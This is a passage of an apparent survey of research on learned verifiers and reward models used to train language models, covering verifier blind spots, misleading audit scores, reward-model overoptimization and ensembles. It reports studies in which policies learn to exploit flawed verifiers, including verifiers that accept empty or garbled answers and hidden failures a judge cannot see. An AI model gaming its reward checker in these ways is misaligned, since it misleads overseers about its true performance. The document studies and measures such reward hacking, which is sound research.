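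Among the flawed verifiers, lenient ones did more harm than strict ones for the same amount of misranking. Arunkumar and colleagues modelled the loss of true quality relative to training on the exact verifier. In their model, the loss equals a constant times the selection error times the share of steps that produced an update. The fitted constant was 1.81 for lenient verifiers and 0.77 for strict ones. They explain that a lenient verifier rewards bad behaviour that the policy can learn, while a strict one mostly wastes part of the training signal. The fit is retrospective and uses only 13 runs.

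### Fewer failures that are harder to detect

A policy can also become harder to judge without any pressure to exploit the judge. In their main experiment, Guan and colleagues used the simulator to select which attempts to keep. They recorded the verdicts of a 27-billion-parameter vision-language judge but did not use them for training.

They concentrated on hovers, failures in which the gripper still holds the cube more than 6 mm above the tray floor. The table shows averages over 20 runs, with 500 attempts per condition. The middle column is a control in which the researchers refitted the policy to all its attempts, successful or not.

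| | Untrained | Refitted to all attempts | Refitted to true successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 66.8% | 66.7% | 97.0% |
| Attempts that end in a hover | 15.9% | 17.6% | 1.8% |
| Hovers that the judge accepts | 31.1% | 41.4% | 50.0% |
| Attempts that end in an accepted hover | 5.0% | 7.2% | 0.9% |

Training the policy on true successes made hovers rare, so the judge accepted far fewer of them. But it accepted half of the hovers that remained, a rate 18.9 percentage points higher than for the untrained policy (95% interval 9.7 to 28.1). Someone relying on the judge to catch hovers would therefore miss a larger share of them.

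The main reason is that the tray's rim hides the gap under the cube from the low camera when the arm holds the cube below the rim. In a separate test in 40 scenes, the judge accepted 148 of 160 hovers below the rim and none of the 160 above it. In the main experiment, the share of hovers below the rim rose from 31.3% for the untrained policy to 52.6% after training on successes.

The pooled counts suggest that this shift accounts for nearly all of the change. For the untrained policy, the judge accepted 86% of hovers below the rim and 6% of the others. If those rates had stayed the same after training, the new mixture of heights would have given an overall acceptance rate of 48%. The observed rate, pooled over all runs, was 49%.

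An earlier test of the judge had not revealed this weakness. All the test's hovers in the tray task were above the rim, and the judge accepted none of them from this camera, so the researchers recorded no blind spot. This is support mismatch in a test set, because the test included hovers but none of the kind that the judge later got wrong.

Refitting alone accounts for 10.3 of the 18.9 points, and keeping only the successes adds the other 8.6. Some of this comes from the design of the controller. At first, the arm's target heights were spread evenly between 4 and 50 mm. Refitting changed the shape of this distribution, which by itself would raise the share of targets below 20 mm from 35% to 41%. The controller also used the same height settings whether or not it released the cube, so learning to release it low could make the remaining hovers low too. The refitting procedure capped the probability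 of release at 98%, so a few hovers always remained. Guan and colleagues did not test whether the effect persists without this cap or with separate height settings. Each run with true successes left only 4 to 15 hovers to measure.

A second camera can help if it shows evidence missing from the first camera's view. For the same 160 hovers below the rim, the judge accepted none from above and 16 from the side, but all 160 from an oblique angle.

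### When a perfect checker seems to get worse

The judge in the robot experiment missed a larger share of the remaining hovers, but an audit score can also fall when the verifier is perfect. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) studies tasks in which an output is correct only if it meets two requirements, F and M. A verifier checks only F, and developers audit it by measuring how well its scores predict overall correctness on the policy's latest outputs.

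The audit uses the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the verifier scores a randomly chosen correct output above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and random scores would give 0.5.

Let q be the share of wrong outputs that meet F and fail only M. A random wrong output then fails F with probability 1 − q, so

AUC = (1 − q) · A_own + q · A_cross.

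Here A_own is the probability that the verifier scores a correct output above one that fails F, and A_cross is the probability that it scores a correct output above one that meets F but fails M. A perfect checker of F has an A_own of 1. Its A_cross is 1/2 because it gives the same score to every output that meets F. Its AUC is therefore 1 − q/2.

One task uses GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and requires the right answer in a box. Training raised the share of boxed answers from 42% to 98%. It also raised q, the share of failures that were wrong answers in boxes, from 0.16 to 0.96. A format checker cannot distinguish these failures from right answers, so the AUC of a perfect format checker fell from 0.922 to 0.519. In a second task, the policy designed engines that had to be feasible to manufacture and meet a mass target. The AUC of a perfect feasibility checker fell from 0.833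 to 0.515. Both policies improved during training, from 30% to 65% correct on the mathematics task and from 2.6% to 9.5% on the engine task.

Such an audit can give no information about A_own. When q is 0.97 and the AUC is 0.515, every value of A_own from 0 to 1 fits the formula. The audit can also rank the worse of two checkers higher. A learned feasibility checker had an A_own of 0.966, and its A_cross was 0.519 because its scores contained a little information about mass. With these figures, the audit ranks the learned checker above the perfect one whenever q exceeds 0.64. At the observed q of 0.97, the learned checker scored 0.532 and the perfect checker scored 0.515.

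### Refreshing a verifier that was not broken

A developer who sees the AUC fall may retrain the verifier on the policy's new outputs. Cieślak and Łubiński tested this on a task in which language models design programs for analysing heart recordings. F requires a valid program that stays within limits on time, computation and memory. After training, the policies rarely broke these limits. In the Llama runs, no usable group of candidate programs contained both a correct program and one that failed F. In the Phi runs, 64% to 72% of the groups lacked such a pair.

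The original verifiers ranked F perfectly. The researchers retrained them in three ways and measured their AUC for F itself on outputs of the original policies. Each verifier was either a small neural network or a set of decision trees.

| Labels and outputs used for retraining | Llama, network | Llama, trees | Phi, network | Phi, trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
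| Overall correctness, new outputs only | 0.883 | 0.567 | 0.908 | 0.519 |
| True labels for F, new outputs only | 0.999 | 0.765 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| True labels for F, new and old outputs | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The first kind of retraining used labels for the wrong question, since outputs that met F but failed M counted as negative examples. The damage was larger on outputs of a third model, Gemma, where the AUC for F fell to between 0.49 and 0.71. The verifiers with true labels for F did better, but one of the four still lost nearly a quarter of its AUC because the new outputs contained too few failures of F to learn from. Adding an equal number of old outputs prevented the loss. A relabelling loop that keeps all earlier labels already has this protection, provided the earlier data contain enough failures of each kind.

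Cieślak and Łubiński also considered an automatic rule under which developers retrain a verifier on overall correctness whenever its audit AUC falls by at least 0.05. The rule would have triggered retraining for all four verifiers, and the average AUC for F would have dropped from 1.000 to 0.719. When such a verifier helped to select one of 16 candidates, the share of selections that broke the limits would have risen from 14.8% to 17.9%. An audit of F itself on a fixed reference set would not have triggered any retraining. The researchers had predicted that retraining would reliably improve the audit score for Phi, but it did not.

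An experiment on online comments tested which old examples matter. A simple text classifier had to recognize comments without annoyance, and its training data contained only eight annoyed ones. Its AUC for annoyance was 0.545. Adding 80 random comments raised this to 0.550, while adding 80 annoyed comments raised it to 0.606. Training on the full data gave 0.679. The researchers chose this task after seeing the data, so the result illustrates the explanation more than it tests it.

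Developers can repair the audit directly by labeling which requirement each wrong output fails and then measuring A_own. This takes more labeling as the policy improves. At q = 0.97, they have to label about 33 random failures to find one that fails F.

They can instead build two test sets from stored failures, with different known values of q. Suppose the AUC is 0.9 at q = 0.2 and 0.6 at q = 0.8. Then

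0.8 · A_own + 0.2 · A_cross = 0.9 and 0.2 · A_own + 0.8 · A_cross = 0.6,

which gives A_own = 1 and A_cross = 0.5. The cost of this method does not depend on the current policy's q, but the stored failures have to resemble those that the verifier will face later. In one test on different outputs, A_own itself fell from 0.965 to 0.821. A failure of F that involves a new strategy may be missing from the store altogether.

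### Identical questions under two labels

Even an exact reward does not determine behaviour outside the training data. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built an example of this in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. It works like the two-worlds proof, except that the learner is a policy instead of a verifier.

One experiment put either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" in front of multiple-choice science questions. It trained language models on a mixture of two behaviours, named Alice and Bob. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, while Bob refuses under A and answers correctly under B. After this training, a model started about half its responses as Alice and the rest as Bob, under either label.

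The models then underwent reinforcement learning on questions with label A only, with correct answers rewarded. The rewards did not depend on the name, but the models learned to respond almost always as Alice. Gemma 3 27B, the largest model tested, went from 46.4% to 91.8% correct under label A and from 44.3% to 0.0% under label B. The main experiments used a model with 1 billion parameters, which ended at 63.0% under label A and 0.0% under label B. Training on label B instead reversed the pattern. Since the questions were identical under both labels, the models had not lost the knowledge needed to answer them.

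A simple model explains the result. Suppose the policy is a mixture of fixed behaviours with weights w_i, and behaviour i earns an average reward of r_i on the training questions. The weights come from adjustable scores through the softmax function, which makes them positive and sum to 1. Gradient ascent changes the score of behaviour i at the rate

w_i(r_i − R),

where R is the average reward of the whole mixture. Bob earns nothing under label A, so his weight shrinks to zero. What either behaviour does under label B does not enter the formula.

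A third behaviour that answered correctly under both labels would earn the same reward as Alice, so the reward would not favour either, just as the training data in the two-worlds proof do not favour either labelling. As in the simplest example of Moya and colleagues, the more common of two equally rewarded behaviours would increase its lead, so the starting weights would decide between Alice and the third behaviour. The experiment could not show how often ordinary training would favour the third behaviour, because the mixture did not include it.

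The result does not depend on the artificial labels. In another version, one behaviour was answering science questions and the other was answering reading-comprehension questions. Training on reading comprehension raised accuracy there from 17.2% to 34.3%, while accuracy on the science questions fell from 36.5% to zero. The model could still distinguish the two kinds of question by their content.

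One version of the experiment marks questions with years, which resembles repeated retraining on recent data. Each behaviour in the mixture answered questions up to a cutoff year and refused later ones. Training on questions marked 2025, and then 2026, improved accuracy on each year in turn. Accuracy on questions marked 2027 stayed at zero because every behaviour refused them.

### From constructed settings to ordinary ones

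A perfect checker's AUC can fall from 0.833 to 0.515 on the engine task, so a falling AUC does not prove that a checker has deteriorated. One constructed example is enough to show this, however unusual the task may be. Estimating how much harm to expect on other tasks requires more evidence, and results vary even between similar experiments.

Arunkumar and colleagues repeated their training runs with different software and hardware, and in some cases a different model. The most harmful verifier in the first experiment, which checks only whether the cited features settle the decision, again lowered true quality compared with exact training in all 10 runs. The loss exceeded two standard errors in seven runs, but it ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, smaller than the original 0.218. They tested several explanations for the difference, including the number of trainable parameters and numerical precision,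 and none accounted for it. The verifier overrated the policy in every run, so someone who measured only the verifier could detect the problem but not predict its size.

Changing the policy can also change which failures occur. In one trial run on a cube-stacking task, Guan and colleagues replaced the scripted controller with a neural network. Only three of the 132 failures in 500 attempts were hovers, too few to confirm or refute the effect they had found with the script.

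Tasks with an exact answer may also be too easy or too narrow. Arunkumar and colleagues converted 14 public sets of access rules into gates, but most decisions there depended on only one or two features. The model already scored 0.759 before training, and 85 of 150 steps with the exact verifier produced no update. The exact score also depended on the task. When they tested the earlier policies on such rules, the one that had learned to pad its explanations got the highest overall score, 0.779, although its precision tied for the lowest. Citing nearly everything scored well on these rules, so the overall score did not reveal the padding.

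The largest gap is in how verifiers come to make their errors. A researcher who makes a checker accept every answer containing "python" knows that the error exists and that the policy can reach it. With a learned verifier, researchers have to discover what the errors are and whether the policy can reach them, and nobody has an exact checker for most of the tasks on which developers use learned verifiers.

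## Experiments with learned reward models and language-model judges

When no exact checker exists, researchers can treat a large reward model's scores as the true labels and train a smaller model to predict them. The large model can then score every output of a policy trained against the small one, which would be too expensive to do with human raters.

### A larger model in place of the truth

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimized a policy against each proxy. As optimization continued, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

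Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting policy. The gold score, measured from its starting level, followed

d(α − βd) for best-of-N, and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. If the gold score peaks at N = 100, for example, the formula predicts that it falls back to its starting level only at an N of about 5 million. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000 and then confirmed it in a new experiment up to N = 60,000.

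Random error in the proxy cannot easily explain the fall. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high proxy score partly selects for noise. The gold score then rises more slowly than the proxy score, but it never falls. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to outputs outside the proxy's training distribution, though they did not measure which outputs lay outside it. Such a fall could occur if a proxy learned from its data that longer answers are better and kept rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

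*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same curve in methods that train a policy directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's preferences in place of a gold score. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the results with about half the error of a quadratic curve. The shape of the curve alone therefore doesn't show that a reward model misjudged new outputs.

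Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the peak depends on the amount of labelled data. In their theoretical model, every response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all responses suits any given prompt. A policy with KL divergence K, trained on M comparisons, can then gain at most

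σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The part with M comes from the number of responses compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other response, so the learner can do no better than choose the highest-rated of these. The largest of n normal variables exceeds the mean by at most about σ√(2 log n), and here n is about 2pM. Doubling this limit requires raising 2pM to roughly the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. Beyond a KL divergence of about log(pM), moving the policy further only risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

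Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain grew roughly in proportion to √(log M), apart from a constant. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well, but M and √M fitted much worse. These experiments used best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled responses, so they didn't test a policy that learns to write new responses.

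Gao and colleagues calculate that collecting new labels during training should also raise the gold score. If developers divide a reinforcement learning run into k equal stages and refit the proxy before each one, the formula adds βd log k to the final gold score. At the distance where a single-stage run peaks, four stages would more than double the gain. Gao and colleagues did not test the calculation, which assumes that α and β stay the same in every stage.

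### Measuring support token by token

In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured which outputs fall outside the reward model's training data. They write β(a|s) for the probability that token a follows text s in that data. An output is unsupported if it contains a token with β(a|s) = 0.

To estimate β, they gave the reward model two outputs, a score and a prediction of the next token, and trained both on the same responses. They weighted the next-token loss at 0.01 relative to the usual preference loss. The network never predicts a probability of exactly zero, so they counted a token as unsupported if its predicted probability was at most one in 10,000.

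They used their 8-billion-parameter gold model to relabel 30,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxies of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters on those pairs. They paired each response that a policy wrote during reinforcement learning with the starting model's response to the same prompt, and checked whether the proxy and the gold model preferred the same one. The results from three runs with different random seeds were as follows.

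| Run | Proxy accuracy, supported responses | Proxy accuracy, unsupported responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.91% | 58.10% |
| 2 | 71.56% | 62.25% |
| 3 | 74.81% | 59.01% |

The proxy was about as accurate on supported responses as on an ordinary test set. On unsupported responses, it kept only about 40% of its advantage over guessing. The share of the policy's responses that were unsupported grew as training continued.

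These figures don't isolate the effect of novelty. Training favours responses that the proxy overrates, so the later, mostly unsupported responses have also undergone more selection for the proxy's mistakes. Longer responses are also more likely to count as unsupported, because one unsupported token is enough, and ordinary reinforcement learning pushed responses close to the maximum length. If each token had a 0.1% chance of being unsupported, about 10% of 100-token responses would contain at least one, compared with about 39% of 500-token responses.

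Support in this sense is also a much weaker condition than coverage. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one in 1,000, counts as supported even though its total probability is 10⁻³⁰⁰. A policy could therefore adopt a new strategy, such as listing cases, without writing any unsupported tokens.

### Giving unsupported tokens the lowest value

Dai and colleagues use β to keep the policy within the supported region. In reinforcement learning, the value Q(s, a) is the total reward that the policy can expect after adding token a to text s. The standard way to compute it is to start with any estimate and repeatedly update it from the values of the tokens that might come next. Dai and colleagues change the update to

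- r(s, a) + γ · (average of Q(s′, a′) over the policy's next tokens a′), if β(a|s) > 0;
- Q_min, if β(a|s) = 0.

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the text after token a is added, and γ is a discount factor below 1. Q_min is the lowest value any token could have, r_min/(1 − γ), where r_min is the smallest possible reward.

The penalty also lowers the value of tokens that lead to unsupported ones. Suppose that after a supported token, the policy generates a supported continuation 90% of the time, for a final score of 4, and an unsupported one 10% of the time, which the proxy overrates at 9. Ignoring the discount, the supported token's ordinary value is 4.5. Replacing the 9 with a penalty value of −15 lowers it to 2.1, and it rises to 4 as the policy learns to avoid the unsupported continuation.

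The guarantee follows in three steps.

1. Take any two estimates of Q and update both. They now agree on every unsupported token, and on supported tokens they differ by at most γ times their largest previous difference. Repeated updates therefore bring all estimates to the same final values.
2. In these final values, unsupported tokens have Q_min and no supported token has less. A policy that chooses the token with the highest value, and breaks ties in favour of supported tokens, writes only supported ones.
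3. Once the policy does this, the penalty no longer enters any average, so supported tokens have their ordinary values. Further improvement works as in ordinary reinforcement learning, and continues until the policy is the best of those that use only supported tokens.

"Best" here means best according to the proxy. The theorem shows that the policy stays among supported outputs, but the proxy can still be wrong there, and it disagreed with the gold model on about a quarter of supported pairs. The proof also assumes exact values and an exact β, whereas the implementation estimates both with neural networks. The implementation adds the penalty to PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method for language models. Thresholds for β from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶ worked well, while 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁷ slowed improvement. A threshold that is too high penalizes familiar tokens, and one that is too low fails to penalize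 new ones.

With all three proxies, the method raised the gold score throughout training and kept unsupported tokens rare. Most of the five comparison methods, which included a KL penalty and two kinds of ensemble, eventually lowered the gold score. With the method, the policy could also move further from its starting point, in KL divergence, without harm than it could with the KL penalty.

In a separate test, Dai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on an existing preference dataset and used GPT-4o to compare the policy's responses with those of the starting model.

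| Training method | Win rate after 79 steps | Win rate after 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Ensemble, lowest score counts | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| Lowest value for unsupported tokens | 57.5% | 61.5% |

However, an unsupported token gets the lowest value even when it begins a correct solution. If no training solution starts with a certain word, the policy learns to avoid that word, along with any better method it would have introduced. As with the pessimistic methods described earlier, the best policy within the data may be much worse than the best policy overall. Dai and colleagues add that a prompt unlike those in the reward data may have no supported response.

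*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) examines policies trained first on fixed data, with a penalty for departing from a reference policy, and then on their own new outputs. It finds that a stronger penalty in the first stage can increase reward hacking in the second.

### Why ensembles help only in part

Another way to detect new outputs is to train several reward models and look for disagreement. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds, and trained five reward models from each. All 25 had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points across tasks and sizes. But like the two verifiers in the algebra example, they disagreed on other outputs. Given the same 16 responses, two reward models from different pretraining runs scored different ones highest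 more than half the time, and their rankings diverged further as reinforcement learning changed the policy.

Averaging the scores of five reward models reduced the harm. On a summarization task with the largest reward models, summaries chosen by best-of-N selection with one reward model beat the unselected summaries 85.3% of the time. Averaging five models from the same pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and using five models from different pretraining runs raised it to 90%.

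Averaging removes only the errors that the members don't share. If the errors of k members all have variance v, and each pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

v(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

At ρ = 0.5, five members reduce the variance to 60% of v, and adding more members cannot reduce it below 50%. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) also notes that a useful guarantee must apply to the candidate the ensemble selects. Selection favours candidates on which the members err in the same direction, so an average over all candidates can look good even when the selected one is poor.

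Eisenstein and colleagues found several errors that all members of an ensemble shared. When they trained an assistant for helpfulness, the share of answers in list format rose to about 50%, compared with 8% in the preference data, where lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers. Summaries doubled in length when the ensemble had been trained on summary quality, and became short and vague when it had been trained on factual accuracy.

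At a rate of 8%, each reward model's training data contained roughly 3,500 lists, so the format was not new. Lists in reply to questions that don't call for them may have been new, but the experiment did not separate these from other lists. Eisenstein and colleagues offer the explanation that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad outputs, but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

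Rejectron, the abstention algorithm described earlier, also relies on disagreement, but it searches all the candidate verifiers for one that disagrees and assumes that one of the candidates is perfect. A five-member ensemble includes only a few candidates, and all five can be wrong at once. In the later experiments of Dai and colleagues, ensembles of four reward models still allowed over-optimization, whether they used the lowest score or the average score minus a penalty for disagreement. The models in each ensemble differed only in the random seed used for reward training, which is the less diverse of the two kinds of ensemble that Eisenstein and colleagues compared.

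### Unfamiliar generators, subjects and formats

Reasoning verifiers often remain useful on outputs that differ from their training data. Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (*Beyond Solver Verdicts*, 2026) trained one to judge whether a language model had correctly translated a word problem into formal logic. A program called a solver can check whether a set of formulas is consistent, but a translation that reverses a ">" may be just as consistent as the right one. If a reference translation is available, the solver can check exactly whether the model's translation is equivalent to it. They used such checks to label their training data, then fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter language model to answer "Yes" or "No" without seeing the reference. The verifier's score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

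On 950 translations written by language models, the verifier ranked correct translations above wrong ones with an AUC of 0.961. Some of the word problems had also appeared in training, but removing them lowered the AUC only to 0.955. On six styles of formal problem absent from the training data, the AUC ranged from 0.642, not much better than chance, to 0.964, about the same as on familiar styles.

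The verifier's AUC depended heavily on how it gave its score. Two reward models with the same base model and training data, but which scored each step separately, reached only 0.756 and 0.762 on the 950 translations. On a smaller test set, training on one label for the whole translation raised the AUC from 0.827 to 0.920, and replacing the added classification layer with the "Yes" or "No" answer raised it further to 0.983.

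The tests on new styles used a kind of mistake that the verifier's training data already included. Singh and colleagues made the wrong translations by editing correct ones, for example by reversing a comparison or changing a constant. A policy that changes its strategy may make mistakes that such edits don't produce.

Other studies changed the questions or the model that wrote the answers:

- *HSRM* (2026) trained small verifiers that read the policy's internal activations instead of its text. The training questions came from one of two easier mathematics collections, and the test questions from OlympiadBench, a harder one. The verifiers beat a small text-based verifier and came close to a 7-billion-parameter one, but all of them fell well short of always picking a correct answer when one was available.
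- *AutoPyVerifier* (2026) learned short checking programs from the outputs of GPT-4.1 and applied them to other models. The gains reached 54.4 points on the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, but some programs transferred weakly and a few did not help or made the results slightly worse.
- *SCI-Verifier* (2025) changed the wording of the verifier's instructions, which cost its two verifiers less than one point of accuracy.

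The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* reports similarly mixed results. Reward models trained on easy tasks can improve a policy on harder ones. But implicit reward models, which derive their scores from a policy trained on preferences, lost up to 7% of their accuracy on another policy's responses. Verifiers for reasoning steps also did much worse when researchers added new scenarios or misleading text to math questions.

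Unfamiliar outputs can be easier to judge. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compared how well language models verify their own solutions and those of models from another family. Stronger models were worse at verifying their own solutions but better at verifying the other family's. A model tends to accept solutions that resemble its own, even wrong ones, so judging solutions in a different style can remove a source of error. "Unfamiliar" here means unlike what the verifier would write, which may differ from the labelled outputs in its training data.

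### Good scores before training, exploitation during it

None of these transfer tests let the policy adapt to the verifier. Wan and colleagues distinguish three ways to validate a verifier: checking its agreement with human labels, measuring the performance of the policy it trains, and searching for its mistakes. *From Accuracy to Robustness* applied similar measures to verifiers for mathematical answers, and the verifiers' rankings differed by measure.

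In that study, a rule-based checker compared each answer with a reference, and a learned verifier judged only the answers the checker rejected. The researchers tried a general-purpose model with 1.5 billion parameters as the verifier, then fine-tuned it for verification. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall is the share of right answers that the verifier accepts. Both are measured only on answers the checker rejected.

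| Learned verifier | Precision | Recall | Policy's best average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, rules only | – | – | 55.0% |
| Original model | 0.68 | 0.49 | 57.3% |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.73 | 0.62 | 55.6% |

Fine-tuning improved both measures of the verifier, but the policy learned to exploit the fine-tuned version, and most of the benefit disappeared. The researchers detected the exploitation by comparing the training reward with GPT-4o's verdicts. When they searched for mistakes, every verifier that wrote out its reasoning accepted some answers with no real content, such as empty or garbled ones. Verifiers that gave only a verdict were much more resistant, and a training run with one of them showed no exploitation.

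Singh and colleagues found an advantage for "generative" verifiers, but they use the word differently from the mathematics study. Their verifier answers with a single word and writes no reasoning, so in this respect it resembles the more robust verifiers in the mathematics study.

*When Good Verifiers Go Bad* (2026) shows that a verifier can help on one task and harm on another. A model that reads images and text generated answers, a verifier judged which were better, and the model was trained on those preferences. On MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems, accuracy on held-out questions rose from 65% to 73%. On MMMU, which covers many subjects, accuracy across six combinations of model and verifier rose by an average of 3.5 points on the training questions but fell by 1.4 on held-out questions, a decline that developers would have missed if they had checked only the training questions.

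Training against a learned verifier does not always lead to exploitation. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that a 120-billion-parameter language model agreed with the correct verdicts on 95.24% of test answers. In its training experiments, a strong model-based verifier was especially important when the answers were hard to check by rule. A policy trained with such a verifier can still learn to exploit the remaining 5% or so of errors, but a rule-based verifier would reject many correct answers of the kinds that rules often misjudge.

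### When the reference is also a learned model

A gold model can also make mistakes on new outputs. In the experiment by Dai and colleagues, a response that is unfamiliar to the proxy may also be unfamiliar to the gold model, because their training data were similar. If each model independently picks the truly better response 70% of the time, the two agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%, which matches the lowest figure in Dai and colleagues' table. An agreement of 58% could therefore reflect errors in both models, and the proxy's accuracy by human standards could be higher than 58%.

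If the two models share errors, the test hides failures. Eisenstein and colleagues scored the same policies with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data and with a general language model not trained on those data. The language model detected more reward hacking. Gao and colleagues used the same architecture for their gold and proxy models, and they warn that correlated errors could make their results differ from those with human raters.

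The studies also define a new output differently. Dai and colleagues estimated the probability of each token under the training data, and Eisenstein and colleagues compared the frequency of particular features before and after training. The studies that tested new generators, subjects and instructions don't report how probable the test outputs were under the verifier's training distribution. So a new formal style on which the AUC was 0.964 may be far from the training data or differ from it only superficially.

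## Observations of trained and deployed models

A learned verifier scores novel outputs only if training leads the policy to produce them, and researchers disagree about how often this happens. Much of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

### Does training create new solutions?

The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability s, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − s)^k. In practice, researchers draw n attempts, with n at least k, count the c successes, and estimate pass@k for the problem as

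1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Pass@1 measures how reliable a model is, while pass@k for a large k measures how many problems are within its reach.

Reinforcement learning can raise pass@1, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, while lowering pass@256, the chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Suppose that before training, a model solves each of two problems in 2% of attempts. Training raises this rate to 90% for one problem and lowers it to zero for the other. Average pass@1 rises from 2% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from 99% to 50%.

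*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about nine points at k = 128. Base models also gave high probability to the trained models' responses, although this check used only two problems. The paper concludes that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. Training on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, raised the whole pass@k curve.

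*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared models question by question, with up to 16,384 attempts at each. Some were trained with ProRL, a method for long training runs whose developers argue that it extends what a model can solve. Of 3,404 questions, the later ProRL model solved 48 that its base model never solved and failed on 175 that the base model did solve. On a hard graph-colouring task, training raised accuracy from 12% to 96%, but both models reached 100% with 2,048 attempts.

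Lucky guesses complicate these comparisons. Answers on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A model guessing at random would have about a 64% chance of answering a given problem correctly at least once in 1,024 attempts, and would almost always do so in 8,192. Wu and colleagues report that with 8,192 attempts, the base model solved 93.3% of the 2024 problems and the earlier ProRL model solved 83.3%. Since training also made the final answers less varied, the ProRL model may have scored lower partly because it made fewer lucky guesses.

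*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts an attempt only if both its answer and its reasoning are correct, and finds that training helps at every k by this measure. But guessing cannot explain all of the earlier results, because Yue and colleagues saw the same reversal on programming problems, where a guess rarely passes every test. They also read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest school problems it had solved, and found correct reasoning for 24 of them.

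The best evidence that reinforcement learning can produce new solutions comes from a task in which researchers could inspect every step. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, used a small grammar whose rules expand a symbol into a string, for example b into dff. The model had to contract a long string back to one symbol. Its pretraining data applied one rule at a time, which on the harder problems takes more text than the model was allowed to write. The pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts because it had learned to combine several rules into one valid step. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained an existing language model, Qwen3-4B, to simplify logical circuits.

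The reward in the grammar task checked only the format and the final symbol, so it could have reinforced invalid steps. GRPO mostly avoided this because it compares successes with failures on the same problem. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed, and an invalid step appears in 2 of the successes and 9 of the 12 failures. The step is more common among failures, so GRPO makes it rarer. Fine-tuning on only the successful attempts reinforces the step, and models trained this way accumulated many invalid steps.

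Ordinary training runs on language models seem to produce fewer new solutions than training on the grammar task did. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found 29 school problems that the model had started to get right after a short run, all of which the base model could solve within 64 attempts. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), Cai, Fang and colleagues trained five models with ordinary RLVR, and average pass@256 fell by 0.5 points. When each of three rounds also included a stronger model's solutions to about 20 problems near the limit of the policy's ability, average pass@256 rose to 9.8 points above that of the base models. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR can nevertheless build new solutions by making each sub-skill reliable enough to combine with others.

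### Reweighting can be enough

Pass@k compares a policy with its base model, but support mismatch depends on the verifier's training data. Suppose a base model lists cases in one answer in 1,000, and training raises that rate to 40%. Pass@k may show no new solutions, yet a verifier trained on 1,000 of the base model's answers would have had only about one list in its training data. Conversely, a policy could solve a problem for the first time using methods that are common in the verifier's training data.

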